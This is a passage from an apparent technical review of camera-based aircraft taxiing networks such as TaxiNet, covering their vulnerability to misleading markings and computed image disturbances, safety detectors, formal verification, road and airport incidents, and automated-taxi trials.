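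Kadron and colleagues say only that the blue line "probably" acted as noise. They did not mask the line and repeat the estimate, as Chakraborty and Bansal did with the side stripe. The highlighted pixels show what influenced some neurons, but they don't prove the estimate would have been right without the line.

The study also shows that errors can persist from one image to the next. The most common pattern of neurons linked to a wrong cross-track estimate occurred in 403 images, including 34 in a row.

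### Why the two groups disagree about shadows

Two years after the side-stripe study, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, extended it to five runways, three times of day and two types of sky. The evening images included the aircraft's shadow, but the evening failure set was much like the morning one. They concluded that the shadow had no significant effect, which seems to contradict Fremont and colleagues.

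The main reason is probably that the two groups tested different networks. Boeing's network receives the full color image, while the Stanford type receives only the average of the 16 brightest pixels in each box of 256. The other 240 can darken without changing this average, so a narrow shadow, or the edge of a wide one, can disappear before the image reaches the network.

This processing does not remove a shadow that covers a whole box, because even the brightest pixels become darker. But Chakraborty and colleagues give a similar explanation for the small effect of clouds. Images of the runway under clear and overcast skies differed in color but looked very similar after the software had reduced them.

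The groups also defined failure differently. Fremont and colleagues used the 1.5 m limit, while Chakraborty and colleagues counted only aircraft that left the runway. A shadow that led the aircraft 3 m off its line would count as a failure only in the first study. Fremont and colleagues also tested the whole afternoon, as the shadow moved across the image, while Chakraborty and colleagues tested one evening setting.

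Training also matters, since the Berkeley researchers removed the irregular afternoon results by retraining the network on more varied images. Nobody has run both networks on the same shadowed images with the same definition of failure, so the contribution of each difference is unknown.

### A detector for dangerous images

The same researchers developed a second network that flags images likely to lead to a failure. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023) described the first version, and the 2024 study improved it.

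The detector was trained on 240,000 simulated images from three runways, in the morning and at night. Each image was automatically labeled unsafe if the aircraft's position was in the failure set. The detector thus learned to recognize images that eventually lead the aircraft off the runway, even if the first estimate is only slightly wrong.

The detector estimates the probability of failure for each new image. Chakraborty and colleagues used 40,000 separate images to find an alarm threshold that should catch 99.5% of unsafe images. This threshold was 1.9%, compared with a common choice of 50%, so the detector raises an alarm even when the estimated probability of failure is low.

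They tested it on evening images from the three training runways and from two new ones, at San Francisco and Newark. The table gives averages for all five runways and shows the lowest-scoring airport separately.

| Alarm threshold | Unsafe images caught | All images classified correctly | Classified correctly at San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.0% | 94.3% | 82–85% |
| 1.9% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 70–72% |
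| Readjusted with images from the test conditions | 99.5% | 87.3% | 65–67% |

Catching nearly every unsafe image meant also flagging many safe ones. At San Francisco, the 1.9% threshold caught 99.9% of unsafe images, so almost all its mistakes were false alarms. The mathematical guarantee behind the 99.5% target requires new images to resemble the ones used to set the threshold, so, as the researchers acknowledge, it does not strictly apply to a new runway or time of day.

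Simpler warning signs did not work well. The researchers trained five versions of TaxiNet and treated disagreement between them as a sign of danger, but all five confidently gave wrong estimates in some unsafe positions and disagreed in some safe ones. This gives some reason to doubt that Jiao and colleagues' defense, which measures the variation in a network's output, could be adapted to taxiing. It does not rule that out, because the two methods create variation in different ways.

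Large errors in the position estimate did not reliably predict failure either. From some positions, the aircraft recovered from a large error, while from others a small error grew until the aircraft left the runway. Sato and Chen found a similar mismatch between error size and driving outcome in cars under attack.

### What happens after an alarm

A detector helps only if the aircraft can do something safer than steer by the camera. In the first fallback the researchers tried, the aircraft slows by 0.01 m/s each time the detector flags an image and returns to normal control when an image looks safe. In one test at Grant County, Gupta and colleagues found that this reduced the failure set from 25.75% of the mapped positions and headings to 18.24%. With the improved detector, Chakraborty and colleagues reduced it to 14.83%, which is 42% lower than with no detector or fallback.

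Some of the remaining failures are unavoidable. The 2023 map extends 11 m to either side of the centerline, but an aircraft counts as off the runway at 10 m, so it has already failed across about 9% of the map.

The gain may also look larger than it is, because the aircraft slows gently. The full system handles 25 images a second, and if the detector flags every one, the speed falls by 0.25 m/s each second. From 5 m/s, the aircraft would need 20 seconds and 50 m to stop. The 2024 analysis covers only 10 seconds, after which the aircraft would still be moving at 2.5 m/s, so some apparent successes could be aircraft that hadn't reached the edge yet. This calculation uses the published figures, and the researchers did not report testing it.

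Their second fallback switches from the camera to another source of position data, such as GPS, when the alarm sounds. In the simulation, they gave the controller the true position and heading with random errors, typically about 1 m and 1°. This shrank the failure set considerably, though they give no percentage. Against misleading paint, this fallback has a clear advantage over slowing down because marks on the ground don't affect GPS, but it still depends on the detector raising the alarm.

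The researchers also retrained TaxiNet on images from its failure set, which reduced that set by 20%. At Atlanta, the average estimation error fell by 10% over 125 random runs. However, some starting positions became less safe, and the aircraft still failed where another runway joined from the right. Fremont and colleagues also found that a change in pavement layout, in their case a crossing, remained difficult after retraining.

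Changing the steering rule does not easily solve the problem. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) tested different settings of the same type of controller, allowing for errors in the network's estimates. A controller that responded too strongly to cross-track error overcorrected when the estimated position was wrong and drove the aircraft off the runway. One that gave too much weight to heading error let the aircraft drift while the estimates indicated that it was aligned.

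### Simulated runways and real taxiways

These failures all occurred in simulated images. A simulator can reproduce the geometry of a marking well, but it may not match how wet pavement, glare or worn paint looks through a real camera. For example, Fremont and colleagues noticed that X-Plane seemed to draw rain only when the rain setting was about 25% or higher. Chakraborty and colleagues list access to a realistic simulator as a key assumption of their method, and note that replacing it with real measurements would be expensive.

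Some later tests resemble real taxiing even less. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* used a simulated taxiway with a small wheeled robot in place of the aircraft. The robot also used a camera to follow a centerline, but its camera was much closer to the ground than one mounted on an aircraft's wing.

Speed is another limit, because the simulated Cessna taxied at only 5 m/s. The safety analysis that lists obscured markings as a hazard considers a taxi speed of 25 knots (about 13 m/s), which it describes as relatively low. At that speed, an aircraft with the same heading error moves away from its line more than two and a half times as fast.

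The networks were also prototypes. The Stanford design that Julian and colleagues published has only 32 artificial neurons between its input and output, so it has little capacity to use a line's surroundings to tell a centerline from a side stripe. Boeing's network is much larger, but it also failed often before retraining. A modern network trained on many airports might do better, although none of these studies tested one.

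The aircraft followed white centerlines on runways, but taxiway centerlines are yellow. One of the new runways in the detector tests had yellow lines, which caused TaxiNet to fail. The detector predicted these failures poorly because none of its training runways had yellow lines. Its high average score therefore gives little assurance about markings absent from its training data, which an attacker would be likely to use.

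A network built for taxiways would be trained on images with yellow lines, so this confusion might disappear. But color alone would not distinguish the right line from the wrong one where several yellow lines meet or run close together.

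## Mathematical analysis of TaxiNet under disturbed images

Mathematical analysis can cover every image in a defined set, while simulator tests cover only the conditions tested. Such analyses of TaxiNet show that small, carefully computed changes to the camera image can steer the simulated aircraft off the runway, but also that the system keeps the aircraft on the runway for a large set of ordinary images. None of the published sets includes images with a deliberate mark on the pavement.

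### What a guarantee means

A guarantee about a network specifies a set of inputs and a range of outputs. For every input in the set, the output stays within the range. With images, the set often consists of one image and all its slightly altered versions. Julian and colleagues write this as

‖x̃‖∞ < δ ⟹ |f(x + x̃) − f(x)| < ε

Here x is the original image, x̃ is the change to it, and f is the network's output. δ limits the largest change to any single pixel, ‖x̃‖∞, and ε limits how far the output may move.

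Suppose δ is 0.02, on a brightness scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and ε is 0.5 m of cross-track error. If the guarantee holds, changing every pixel by less than 0.02, even in the worst combination, moves the estimate by less than 0.5 m. The guarantee does not apply to an image in which even one pixel changes by 0.03.

Verification software tries to prove such a statement or find a counterexample, an altered image for which it is false. Guaranteeing closed-loop safety also requires analyzing how the errors affect the steering and the aircraft's motion.

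### Searching for the worst sequence of disturbances

Julian and colleagues looked for dangerous sequences with adaptive stress testing, a search for the most likely series of disturbances that makes a system fail. Even their small image has 128 pixels, and each can change at every step, which gives far too many combinations to try. They reduced the choice to one number per image:

1. The search picks a limit δ and a direction in which to push the rudder command.
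2. Marabou, a verification tool, computes the image change within that limit that pushes the command furthest.
3. The simulator moves the aircraft for one second and draws the next image.
4. The search tries many such sequences. It looks first for one that takes the aircraft more than 10 m from the centerline within 200 m of taxiing, then for one with smaller disturbances, which it treats as more likely.

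The table gives the results when the search could use only full-strength disturbances in either direction.

| Largest change per pixel | Failure found | Time to failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | No | – |
| 0.027 | No | – |
| 0.028 | Yes | 26 s |
| 0.035 | Yes | 21 s |
| 0.040 | Yes | 11 s |

A change of 0.028 is about 7 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. The effect on steering can still be large. In the first image of the failure at 0.035, the disturbance shifted the rudder command by 0.180. Under the team's steering rule, a 12 m change in cross-track error would shift the command by the same amount (calculated from the published rule).

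When the researchers replaced Marabou's result with the most effective of 5,000 random disturbances, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 m from the line at a disturbance size of 0.035. Ordinary camera noise of this size is therefore probably much less dangerous than a computed change.

At 0.040, the disturbances could keep pushing the aircraft left until it ran off the runway. At 0.035 this was not enough, so the search turned the aircraft right first and then sharply left. The aircraft crossed the centerline in a gap between two painted dashes. When the researchers repeated the sequence from other starting points, the aircraft reached the edge only if it crossed in such a gap. The disturbances also darkened the lines along the edge of the pavement, which suggests that the network relied on those lines too.

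The lack of a failure at 0.027 does not prove that the aircraft is safe at that level. Marabou can prove how far one image change moves the command, but the tree search samples only some of the possible sequences and, for the results in the table, started from only one position near the center.

Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, used full knowledge of the network to drive a similar simulated aircraft past the 10 m limit with changes of at most 0.021 per pixel. This figure is not directly comparable with 0.028 because their simulation updated the steering ten times a second instead of once, used a different steering rule and added small random disturbances to the aircraft's motion.

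They also built a filter against such attacks. For each image, it calculates the full range of actual positions and headings the aircraft might have if an attacker had changed every pixel by up to the limit. If the planned steering could be unsafe from any of them, the filter replaces it with the safest available steering. This took about 0.032 seconds per step, fast enough for ten updates a second. With the filter, the aircraft stayed on the runway from the starting point where the attack had succeeded and in all 100,000 sampled trajectories.

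The filter's proof holds only if the attack's strength and the network's ordinary error stay within limits. If the attacker changes one pixel by more than the attack limit, the calculated range may not include the aircraft's true position.

### A second network in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues object that pixel noise doesn't capture other differences between runway images, such as lighting and skid marks. They trained a generator, a network that produces images, to stand in for the camera. Its inputs are the cross-track error, the heading error and two extra numbers that account for other differences between images from the same position.

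They joined the generator to TaxiNet, which gave them one network with four inputs instead of 128. Next they divided the possible cross-track and heading errors into a grid of 128 by 128 cells. For each cell, verification software found the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could cause. The equations of motion then gave every cell the aircraft might enter next. By following these steps from cell to cell, the researchers could check two properties:

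- **The aircraft does not leave the runway.** This holds for starts anywhere on the runway, as long as the heading error is reasonably small. The result is inconclusive for aircraft that start near an edge and point outward. Many of them probably have no time to turn, but the method overestimates where an aircraft can go, so some may be safe.
- **The system guides the aircraft toward the center.** From any start on the runway with less than 10° of heading error, all possible paths narrow to a small region near the center within 16 seconds and stay there.

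This is much stronger evidence than successful runs, because it covers every starting point in the cells, but it applies only to images the generator can produce. The generator was trained on 10,000 simulated images of one 200 m stretch of runway, beginning about 300 m from the start. Its two extra inputs are meant to capture differences along that stretch, such as how much of a centerline dash is visible. It was not trained to produce images of stickers. The aircraft that steered toward a side stripe did so about 110 m along the runway, apparently outside the stretch covered by the proof, so the two results do not conflict.

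The combined network is still a test problem for verification software. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark that checks whether the network's output stays within a margin of the output of a set of simpler linear models. The benchmark uses the same four inputs, so it adds no new kinds of runway images.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents a more faithful image generator than the one used in the 2021 proof. Its extra inputs represent physical quantities, so a guarantee would cover a known range of conditions. On taxiing images, its typical pixel error was 0.032, compared with 0.041 for the earlier generator, and the two have about the same number of parameters.

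If these errors are on a scale from 0 to 1, both are larger than the 0.028 that was enough to cause a failure in adaptive stress testing. They are probably less harmful, because a generator's errors do not target the network's weaknesses. But a proof does not necessarily carry over to the real camera just because the generated images look nearly right, and Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee that it does. They tested their new verification procedure on emergency braking in cars and did not repeat the taxiing proof.

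### From misread images to a probability of failure

Păsăreanu and colleagues analyzed Boeing's larger network without modeling its internal calculations. They replaced the camera and the network with tables of how often the network is wrong. They divided cross-track error into five bands, each 3.2 m wide, and heading error into three ranges, each about 23° wide. They then counted the network's correct and incorrect answers on Boeing's images. The results for heading were:

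| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The network classified cross-track error correctly for 84.2% of images from the center band. But when the aircraft was 4.8 to 8 m to the left, the network placed it in the center band 38.2% of the time. Păsăreanu and colleagues write that the network did not confuse the left and right sides of the line, but their data include eight images where it did.

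These percentages feed into a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. Take an aircraft that starts in the center band and points straight ahead. According to the tables, wrong estimates make the controller turn it right 26.6% of the time. In this simplified model, one such turn moves it into the next band, heading right. From there, the controller wrongly turns right again 3.7% of the time, which takes the heading error past the 35° limit. The probability of this happening in the first two steps is

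0.266 × 0.037 ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1% (calculated from the published tables and controller). Software can add up all such paths over a longer run.

The researchers also tested a check that uses values inside the network to reject doubtful images. It rejected 17.9% of them, and heading accuracy on the rest rose from 70% to 76%. After a rejection the system takes another image, and it gives up after ten rejections in a row. The model treats rejections as independent, so the probability of ten in a row is 0.179¹⁰, about 3 in 100 million. In practice, consecutive images resemble one another, and a mark that triggers one rejection could keep triggering them while it remains in view.

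*Scenario-based Compositional Verification*, the 2025 successor, showed how much such persistent conditions matter. The network classified heading correctly on 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. The researchers then calculated the worst-case probability of exceeding the 8 m or 35° limit over 40 steps, assuming at least a 90% chance that the aircraft started in the center band with its heading roughly straight.

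| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Bright and dark images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is about ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. The researchers advise taking the high probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the model simplifies the aircraft so much. The difference between bright and dark days is more informative than any single percentage.

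They also derived a limit for journeys of unknown length. If the probability of failure in each 20-step period is at most ε, then over k periods it is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

In bright light, ε is 1% and the limit is 9.6% after ten periods. For an arbitrary mix of bright and dark periods, the study uses an ε of 30.6%, and the limit reaches 67% after three periods.

Both studies assume that the images in their data represent those the aircraft will encounter. A deliberate mark violates this assumption. Researchers could treat the presence of a mark as a separate condition, like darkness, and measure the network's errors on images that contain one. This proposal is an inference from the method, and the result would apply only to the kinds of marks in the data.

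### Random noise and the 1 m test

*SAVER* estimates a probability from repeated simulations, without a table of errors. Its test adds random noise to every pixel of the small Stanford image. The aircraft starts 5 m off the centerline and taxis 100 m in 20 seconds. It must have at least a 90% probability of ending within 1 m of the centerline.

The number of runs N comes from

N ≥ ln(2/β) / (2ε²),

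where ε is the allowed error in the estimated probability and β is the chance that the real error is larger. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001, this gives 381 runs, which took two hours.

The aircraft did not pass with the original limit of 1.0 m. The researchers had to widen the limit to 1.9 m to reach 90%. A more cautious method, which uses the worst of 126 runs, widened it to 2.25 m. Both wider limits exceed the 1.5 m that Boeing required of its own system, according to Fremont and colleagues.

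The strength of the noise is less clear. The paper gives it as N(0, 50), where 50 could be the variance or the standard deviation. If it is the variance, as in the paper's notation for another example, and brightness runs from 0 to 255, the typical change is about 7 steps, or 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1. If it is the standard deviation, the noise was about seven times stronger. Either way, the noise was random, so the test does not measure what an attacker could do by choosing the changes.

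### Why a limit on pixel noise does not cover a sticker

In the same 8 by 16 image, the limit on the change to each of the 128 pixels is 0.028. Suppose a bright mark on the pavement raises one pixel from 0.4 to 0.9 and leaves the others unchanged.

| | Noise at the limit | Bright mark |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 128 | 1 |
| Largest change | 0.028 | 0.5 |
| Sum of all changes | 3.6 | 0.5 |

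In total, the mark changes the image only about a seventh as much as the noise does. But its one large change is 18 times the limit, so a proof for the noise does not apply to it. (The software would also lower every pixel by about 0.004 to restore the average brightness, which makes no difference here.)

Raising the limit to 0.5 for every pixel would not solve the problem. The set would then include images in which the real centerline has vanished and another has appeared elsewhere. No network could estimate the position correctly for all of these images, so the proof would fail even for a very good network.

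A better set would let a small patch take any brightness and keep the rest of the image fixed. A 2 × 2 pixel patch fits into the small image in 7 × 15 = 105 positions, and verification software could check each position as a separate problem with four free values. This seems feasible for one image and the small Stanford network, but that is an unpublished estimate. A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no proof that a taxiing network withstands patches or deliberately placed marks. The closest work was the filter by Rober and colleagues, which covers only limited changes to each pixel.

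Even a proof for every patch position would not account for the aircraft's motion. A sticker stays in one place on the ground, so it moves through the image and grows as the aircraft approaches. At 5 m/s and one image a second, a mark 20 m ahead is 5 m closer in each new image. The disturbances in adaptive stress testing could change completely from one second to the next, pushing the aircraft right and then left, which a sticker cannot do. The failures at 0.021 and 0.028 therefore don't establish whether a physical mark would succeed, and neither would a proof against pixel noise.

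A generator could in principle handle this motion if it had extra inputs for the mark's size, brightness and position on the runway, and if the analysis kept those values fixed from one image to the next. Katz and colleagues' proof instead allows the two extra inputs in their generator to take any value in their range at every step.

In an analysis that limited changes to 5%, *VeriX* found that the taxiing network's cross-track estimate depended mainly on the centerline. A mark that resembles a line can change the brightness of plain pavement by much more than 5%, and it also imitates the feature the network uses.

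In the extreme case, a false line could make the image identical to one from an aircraft 3 m further to the side. A network that receives only this image has to give the same estimate for both positions, so at least one estimate is wrong, regardless of training or verification. The system would need other information to tell the two positions apart, such as GPS or a record of the aircraft's position a moment earlier.

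## The field record on roads and at airports

There appears to be no documented case of an attacker using stickers or paint to steer a customer's car off course. But road markings have misled cars without an attacker, and one such error ended in a fatal crash. In several airport trials, aircraft and test vehicles have taxied using cameras, usually together with GPS or lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Human crews have also followed misleading markings and lights on the ground, with disastrous results.

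### A fatal crash between two real lines

On March 23, 2018, a Tesla SUV on Autopilot was heading south on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, toward a point where an exit lane splits off to the left, according to GlobalSpec's *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?*. A gore, a widening triangle of pavement that traffic should not use, separates the highway from the exit lane. The car steered into the gore and crashed at the far end, where a concrete barrier begins.

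GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash* gives the sequence established by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The software lost the lane lines and began to follow lines to the left. About 3.5 seconds before the crash, it detected a right-hand line with high confidence. By then the car was near the middle of the gore, and the software was tracking the painted lines on both sides of it. These lines were 8 inches (20 cm) wide, far more conspicuous than the 1 cm strips in the later Tesla tests.

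Worn paint probably started the error. 4brad's *NTSB report on Tesla Autopilot Silicon Valley Fatality is out*, a blog analysis, notes that the line on the car's left, which becomes the right-hand border of the gore farther on, had faded badly. In this account, the software failed to detect the faded line and probably followed the far border of the gore instead. When the near border became clearer, the software treated it as the lane's right-hand line.

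If that is correct, a line that should have been on the car's left ended up on its right. Tesla's software made the same mistake at Keen Lab's intersection, after the stickers led the car across the gap. In both cases the error began where the correct line was missing or weak, and a real line then kept the car on the wrong path. The crash therefore supports Keen Lab's account of how such an error can develop, but it does not show whether small stickers could have started this one.

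The crash also tested Tesla's argument that the driver can take over. The NTSB attributed it to the limitations of Autopilot, which steered the car into the gore, and to a distracted driver who did not respond. The driver neither braked nor steered, although the last 3.5 seconds alone were more than twice the reaction times that Jing and colleagues cited. GlobalSpec reports that the collision warning gave no alert and the automatic emergency brakes did not activate. Emergency braking also failed to activate in Sato and colleagues' Camry drives, so these systems are a poor safeguard against a car that follows the wrong line.

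The same car had made a similar error 24 days earlier, on February 27, when Autopilot turned the steering wheel 6° toward the gore. Two seconds later, the wheel turned back 1.3°. The car detected the driver's hands on the wheel that day, but the NTSB gave no further details, according to GlobalSpec, so it is unclear whether the driver or the software made the correction. Misleading paint can affect every car that passes over it, and most of those passes may end harmlessly and go unreported.

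After the crash, Tesla improved the vision system and made the warnings for drivers with their hands off the wheel more immediate.

### Reports of Teslas in opposing lanes

Newer complaints describe an outcome like the one in Keen Lab's test, but the cause is much less clear. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, disclosed an investigation of Tesla's FSD. NHTSA said it would assess, among other things, whether the system can detect and respond to lane markings and wrong-way signs.

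The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, reproduces NHTSA's summary of the early reports. Eighteen complaints, two reports filed under the agency's crash-reporting order and two media reports alleged that cars using FSD had entered opposing lanes or crossed double yellow lines. Some reportedly entered the opposing lanes during or after a turn, where painted lines are often interrupted.

This does not show that the paint misled the cars, since a car can detect a double yellow line correctly and still cross it if its planning software chooses a bad path. These are allegations under investigation, and the summary does not identify faded lines, old lines or stickers as the cause.

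The investigation also covers cars that allegedly disobeyed traffic signals. Several of those incidents occurred at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA suspected the problem was repeatable. The agency understood that Tesla had since taken action there. These incidents are another example of a fault tied to one location, though they did not involve a misleading line. An average over many miles of driving could easily hide such a fault.

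By December 2025, according to EVMagz, the total had grown from about 50 violations to 80, drawn from 62 driver complaints, 14 reports from Tesla and four media accounts. This total includes the traffic-signal cases, so it cannot be used to estimate how often cars misread lines. Some of the growth may reflect publicity, because drivers are more likely to complain once they know a regulator is interested. NHTSA asked Tesla for more information about the alleged violations in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025).

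NHTSA moved a separate investigation to a more detailed stage in March 2026. Strong reports in *NHTSA Escalates Investigation into Tesla’s Full Self-Driving-Related Crashes* that the agency is examining whether FSD can recognize when poor visibility has degraded its cameras' view and alert the driver in time. Such a warning would help in fog or glare, but it might not help with a false line in clear weather, when nothing obstructs the cameras' view.

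### Which vehicles have taxied by camera?

Public accounts of automated taxiing usually include the equipment on board and whether a pilot was supervising, but they rarely specify which sensor keeps the vehicle on the centerline. All the systems below come from trials or research projects, not routine service.

| System | Date | Vehicle | Reported sensors | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus ATTOL | 2018–2020 | Commercial aircraft | Cameras, radar, lidar | Test crew |
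| Embraer and Ufes | August 2019 | Business-jet test aircraft | Cameras, lasers, GPS | Pilot in cockpit |
| AirPortMover | Completed March 2022 | Driverless vehicle for aircraft crews | Lidar | Not specified |
| Airbus DragonFly | January 2023 | A350-1000 | Not specified for taxiing | Assistance for pilots |
| Airbus Optimate | 2023–2026 | Electric truck and A350-1000 | Cameras, lidar, radar, GPS, inertial sensors | Pilots on board |
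| Xwing | January 2024 | Cessna Caravan | Not specified for taxiing | Safety pilot |
| Boeing auto taxi | May 2025 | Cessna Caravan | Lidar, with cameras planned | Pilots on board |
| Joby | July 2025 | Cessna Caravan | "Onboard sensors and imagery" | Not specified |

#### Boeing: from TaxiNet to a map

Many TaxiNet simulations use Grant County International Airport in Moses Lake, Washington. These runs are not a record of real taxiing there, and one search found no published account of Boeing testing a camera-guided aircraft at the airport.

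Boeing tested automatic taxiing at NASA's Moffett Field in California. Boeing (2025) describes a specially equipped Cessna Caravan taxiing back and forth on a runway. Engineers in a trailer turned taxi instructions into digital messages and sent them to the aircraft. The crew confirmed each message, then either steered by hand or switched on the automatic system. To make the test more realistic, the team simulated normal airport traffic using what NASA describes as its air traffic control simulation facility.

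Boeing says only that the automatic system uses "sensors and advanced systems". Machine learning guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which was studying the system with Boeing, gives a fuller description. Warwick's Aviation Week report, *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, describes the Moffett Field demonstrations as part of the same joint project and the system as experimental.

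In EASA's description, the system listens to the controller's instructions, locates the aircraft on an airport map and plans a route. The crew checks the route and activates the system, which then operates the thrust, brakes and nosewheel steering. Lidar detects obstacles. Boeing planned to add cameras to identify them, so in this description the cameras do not find the centerline. EASA does not name the sensors that locate the aircraft on the map.

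A map could presumably provide some protection against a false line, because the system could compare the line with its planned route. This would require an accurate position and a current map. EASA makes the crew responsible for checking that the database contains current airport maps and for knowing about any temporary changes. After construction, an outdated map could match an old painted line even though both are wrong.

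In Boeing's earlier patent, the camera also supplements GPS, which Staudinger and colleagues call the primary technique for locating an aircraft under autonomous control. In one version the network's cross-track estimate corrects the GPS position, and in another it directly adjusts the rudder. The patent also covers training on images with "anomalous image artifacts" added, which might make a network less sensitive to unexpected marks.

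#### Airbus: from vision-based flights to a truck

Airbus's Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing (ATTOL) project comes closest to taxiing by vision alone. ASDNews' *Airbus Concludes ATTOL With Fully Autonomous Flight Tests* (2020), which reproduces the company's announcement, says that a commercial aircraft taxied, took off and landed automatically using onboard image recognition. About 450 of the program's more than 500 test flights only collected video for the algorithms. The main demonstration was six flights, each with five takeoffs and landings.

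AIN (2020) reports that the software combined cameras with radar and lidar, so "vision-based" did not necessarily mean camera-only. ATTOL aimed to work without GPS or ground radio beams, which would remove one possible check on a camera-based system that followed the wrong line. Thirty takeoffs and landings are too few to reveal a rare failure during taxiing.

The next project, DragonFly, included taxi assistance for pilots, which Airbus (2023) tested on an A350-1000. Optimate then put an A350 cockpit in an electric truck so that pilots could test automated taxiing without an airliner. Airbus (2024) lists the truck's sensors as lidar, external cameras, GPS and inertial sensors, which track movement without outside signals. FlightGlobal also lists radar. During tests, the collision-avoidance system treated the truck as if it had the A350's wingspan of 64.7 m.

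Pilots in the truck followed controllers' instructions among real traffic at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris, according to Aerospace America. The head of the project, Jonathan Rigaud, compared some of the functions to lane assist in cars, but another Airbus researcher, Matthieu Gallas, told Insurance Journal (2024) that the airport tasks were "much more critical and complicated" than those of the car industry.

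The team concluded that GPS alone was not robust enough to locate an aircraft on the ground. Rigaud told Min (2026), in *Airbus at Vivatech*, that Airbus was testing visual navigation and combining data from several sources to avoid depending on one system. He also said that pilots would keep making the decisions. This combination is more promising against a false line than a camera alone, but the outcome would depend on how much weight the software gives each sensor when they disagree. Airbus has not published those weights, and its representatives declined to share initial results or criteria for success with Aerospace America.

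*Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that Optimate ended in October 2026 after three years and 500 hours of testing. Airbus had described its final A350 mission as the last research step before decisions on production and certification. But cameras may become more important in later aircraft. Airbus (2026) wants to move from ground equipment and satellite aids toward onboard computer vision, although its vision-based landing system is still far from certification.

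#### Embraer and smaller developers

In August 2019, the Brazilian manufacturer Embraer and the Federal University of Espírito Santo (Ufes) fitted a test aircraft with a system the university had developed for autonomous cars. The system combined cameras, laser sensors and GPS, according to Aerospace Testing International's *Embraer conducts first autonomous aircraft test in Brazil*. The aircraft followed a preset path, so it did not need painted lines to find its route. AviationPros' *Embraer and Ufes Conduct First Autonomous Aircraft Test in Brazil* (2019) reports that the aircraft covered the runway, taxi area and apron while a pilot in the cockpit stood by to intervene.

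Several American developers use the Cessna Caravan, the type of aircraft in the Stanford simulations. Xwing's Caravan had flown more than 500 autonomous hours over 250 flights by January 2024. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFWERX Autonomy Prime, Xwing partner for autonomous flight demonstration* says the aircraft could taxi and fly without human input, but Edwards Air Force Base's *AFWERX Autonomy Prime, Xwing partner for autonomous flight demonstration* (2024) shows a safety pilot preparing for takeoff. Flight hours include little taxiing, so the total is a poor measure of experience on the ground.

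Joby's Caravan taxied autonomously at a military base in Hawaii on July 29, 2025. The Air Force Materiel Command's *Autonomous aircraft capabilities showcased by AFWERX, Joby at Department-Level Exercise* (2025) mentions sensors and imagery but does not explain how the aircraft found the taxiway. Reliable Robotics has also worked with NASA on an automated Caravan. AVweb's *NASA, Reliable Robotics Begin Autonomous C208 Trials* says those trials include degraded GPS, which makes another source of position data more important.

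Automated ground vehicles at airports are a related case, but they do not necessarily follow painted lines. AviationPros (2022) describes AirPortMover, a research project to carry aircraft crews in a driverless vehicle. The lidar manufacturer Ibeo developed it with Kiel University and Airbus Operations, then presented it at Rostock-Laage airport in Germany.

None of these programs is a camera-only centerline follower in regular service. One could still exist, particularly on an airport vehicle or in a private trial, since developers publish so little about their sensors. Most of the documented systems relied on more than a camera, had a person ready to intervene, or both. TaxiNet is therefore unusual in depending on a single image, and a result from TaxiNet alone cannot predict how the larger systems would respond to a false line.

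### Pilots have followed the wrong markings too

Markings and lights can also mislead pilots, so a person in the cockpit is not a complete safeguard. On October 31, 2000, a Singapore Airlines Boeing 747 tried to take off from a partly closed runway at Taipei's main airport, at night in heavy rain. It hit construction equipment, and 83 of the 179 people on board died.

The correct runway was parallel to the closed one and just beyond it. Taiwanese investigators found that the painted taxiway centerline leading to the correct runway was interrupted near the closed one. The crew followed green centerline lights that curved onto the closed runway, which were more closely spaced than the lights leading straight ahead. As at Keen Lab's intersection, the marking for the correct path had a gap and a stronger cue led the wrong way.

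Several checks failed to stop the error. The runways pointed in the same direction, so the compass heading looked right. A cockpit display using the correct runway's radio beam showed the aircraft was not lined up, but the crew trusted the view through the windshield. Controllers could not see the aircraft through the rain and had no ground radar. The accident is a warning to designers of systems that combine sensors, because a second source of position data does not help if the crew or the software disregards it.

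On October 8, 2001, the crew of a small business jet took the wrong taxiway in thick fog at Milan's Linate airport. The jet crossed an active runway and an airliner hit it during takeoff, killing 118 people. Italian investigators criticized the poor condition of the airport's markings and signs. The jet's crew had told the controller they were approaching a marking labeled S4, which could have revealed their position, but the marking was not on the official charts and the controller did not recognize it. The airport's ground radar was out of service.

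The Linate crew turned onto the wrong taxiway rather than drifting off a centerline, so perfect centerline tracking would have kept them on the wrong route. An automatic system needs to know which line it is following as well as its distance from that line. TaxiNet estimates only the distance and the angle, while Boeing's later system uses a map and route to determine which line it is following.

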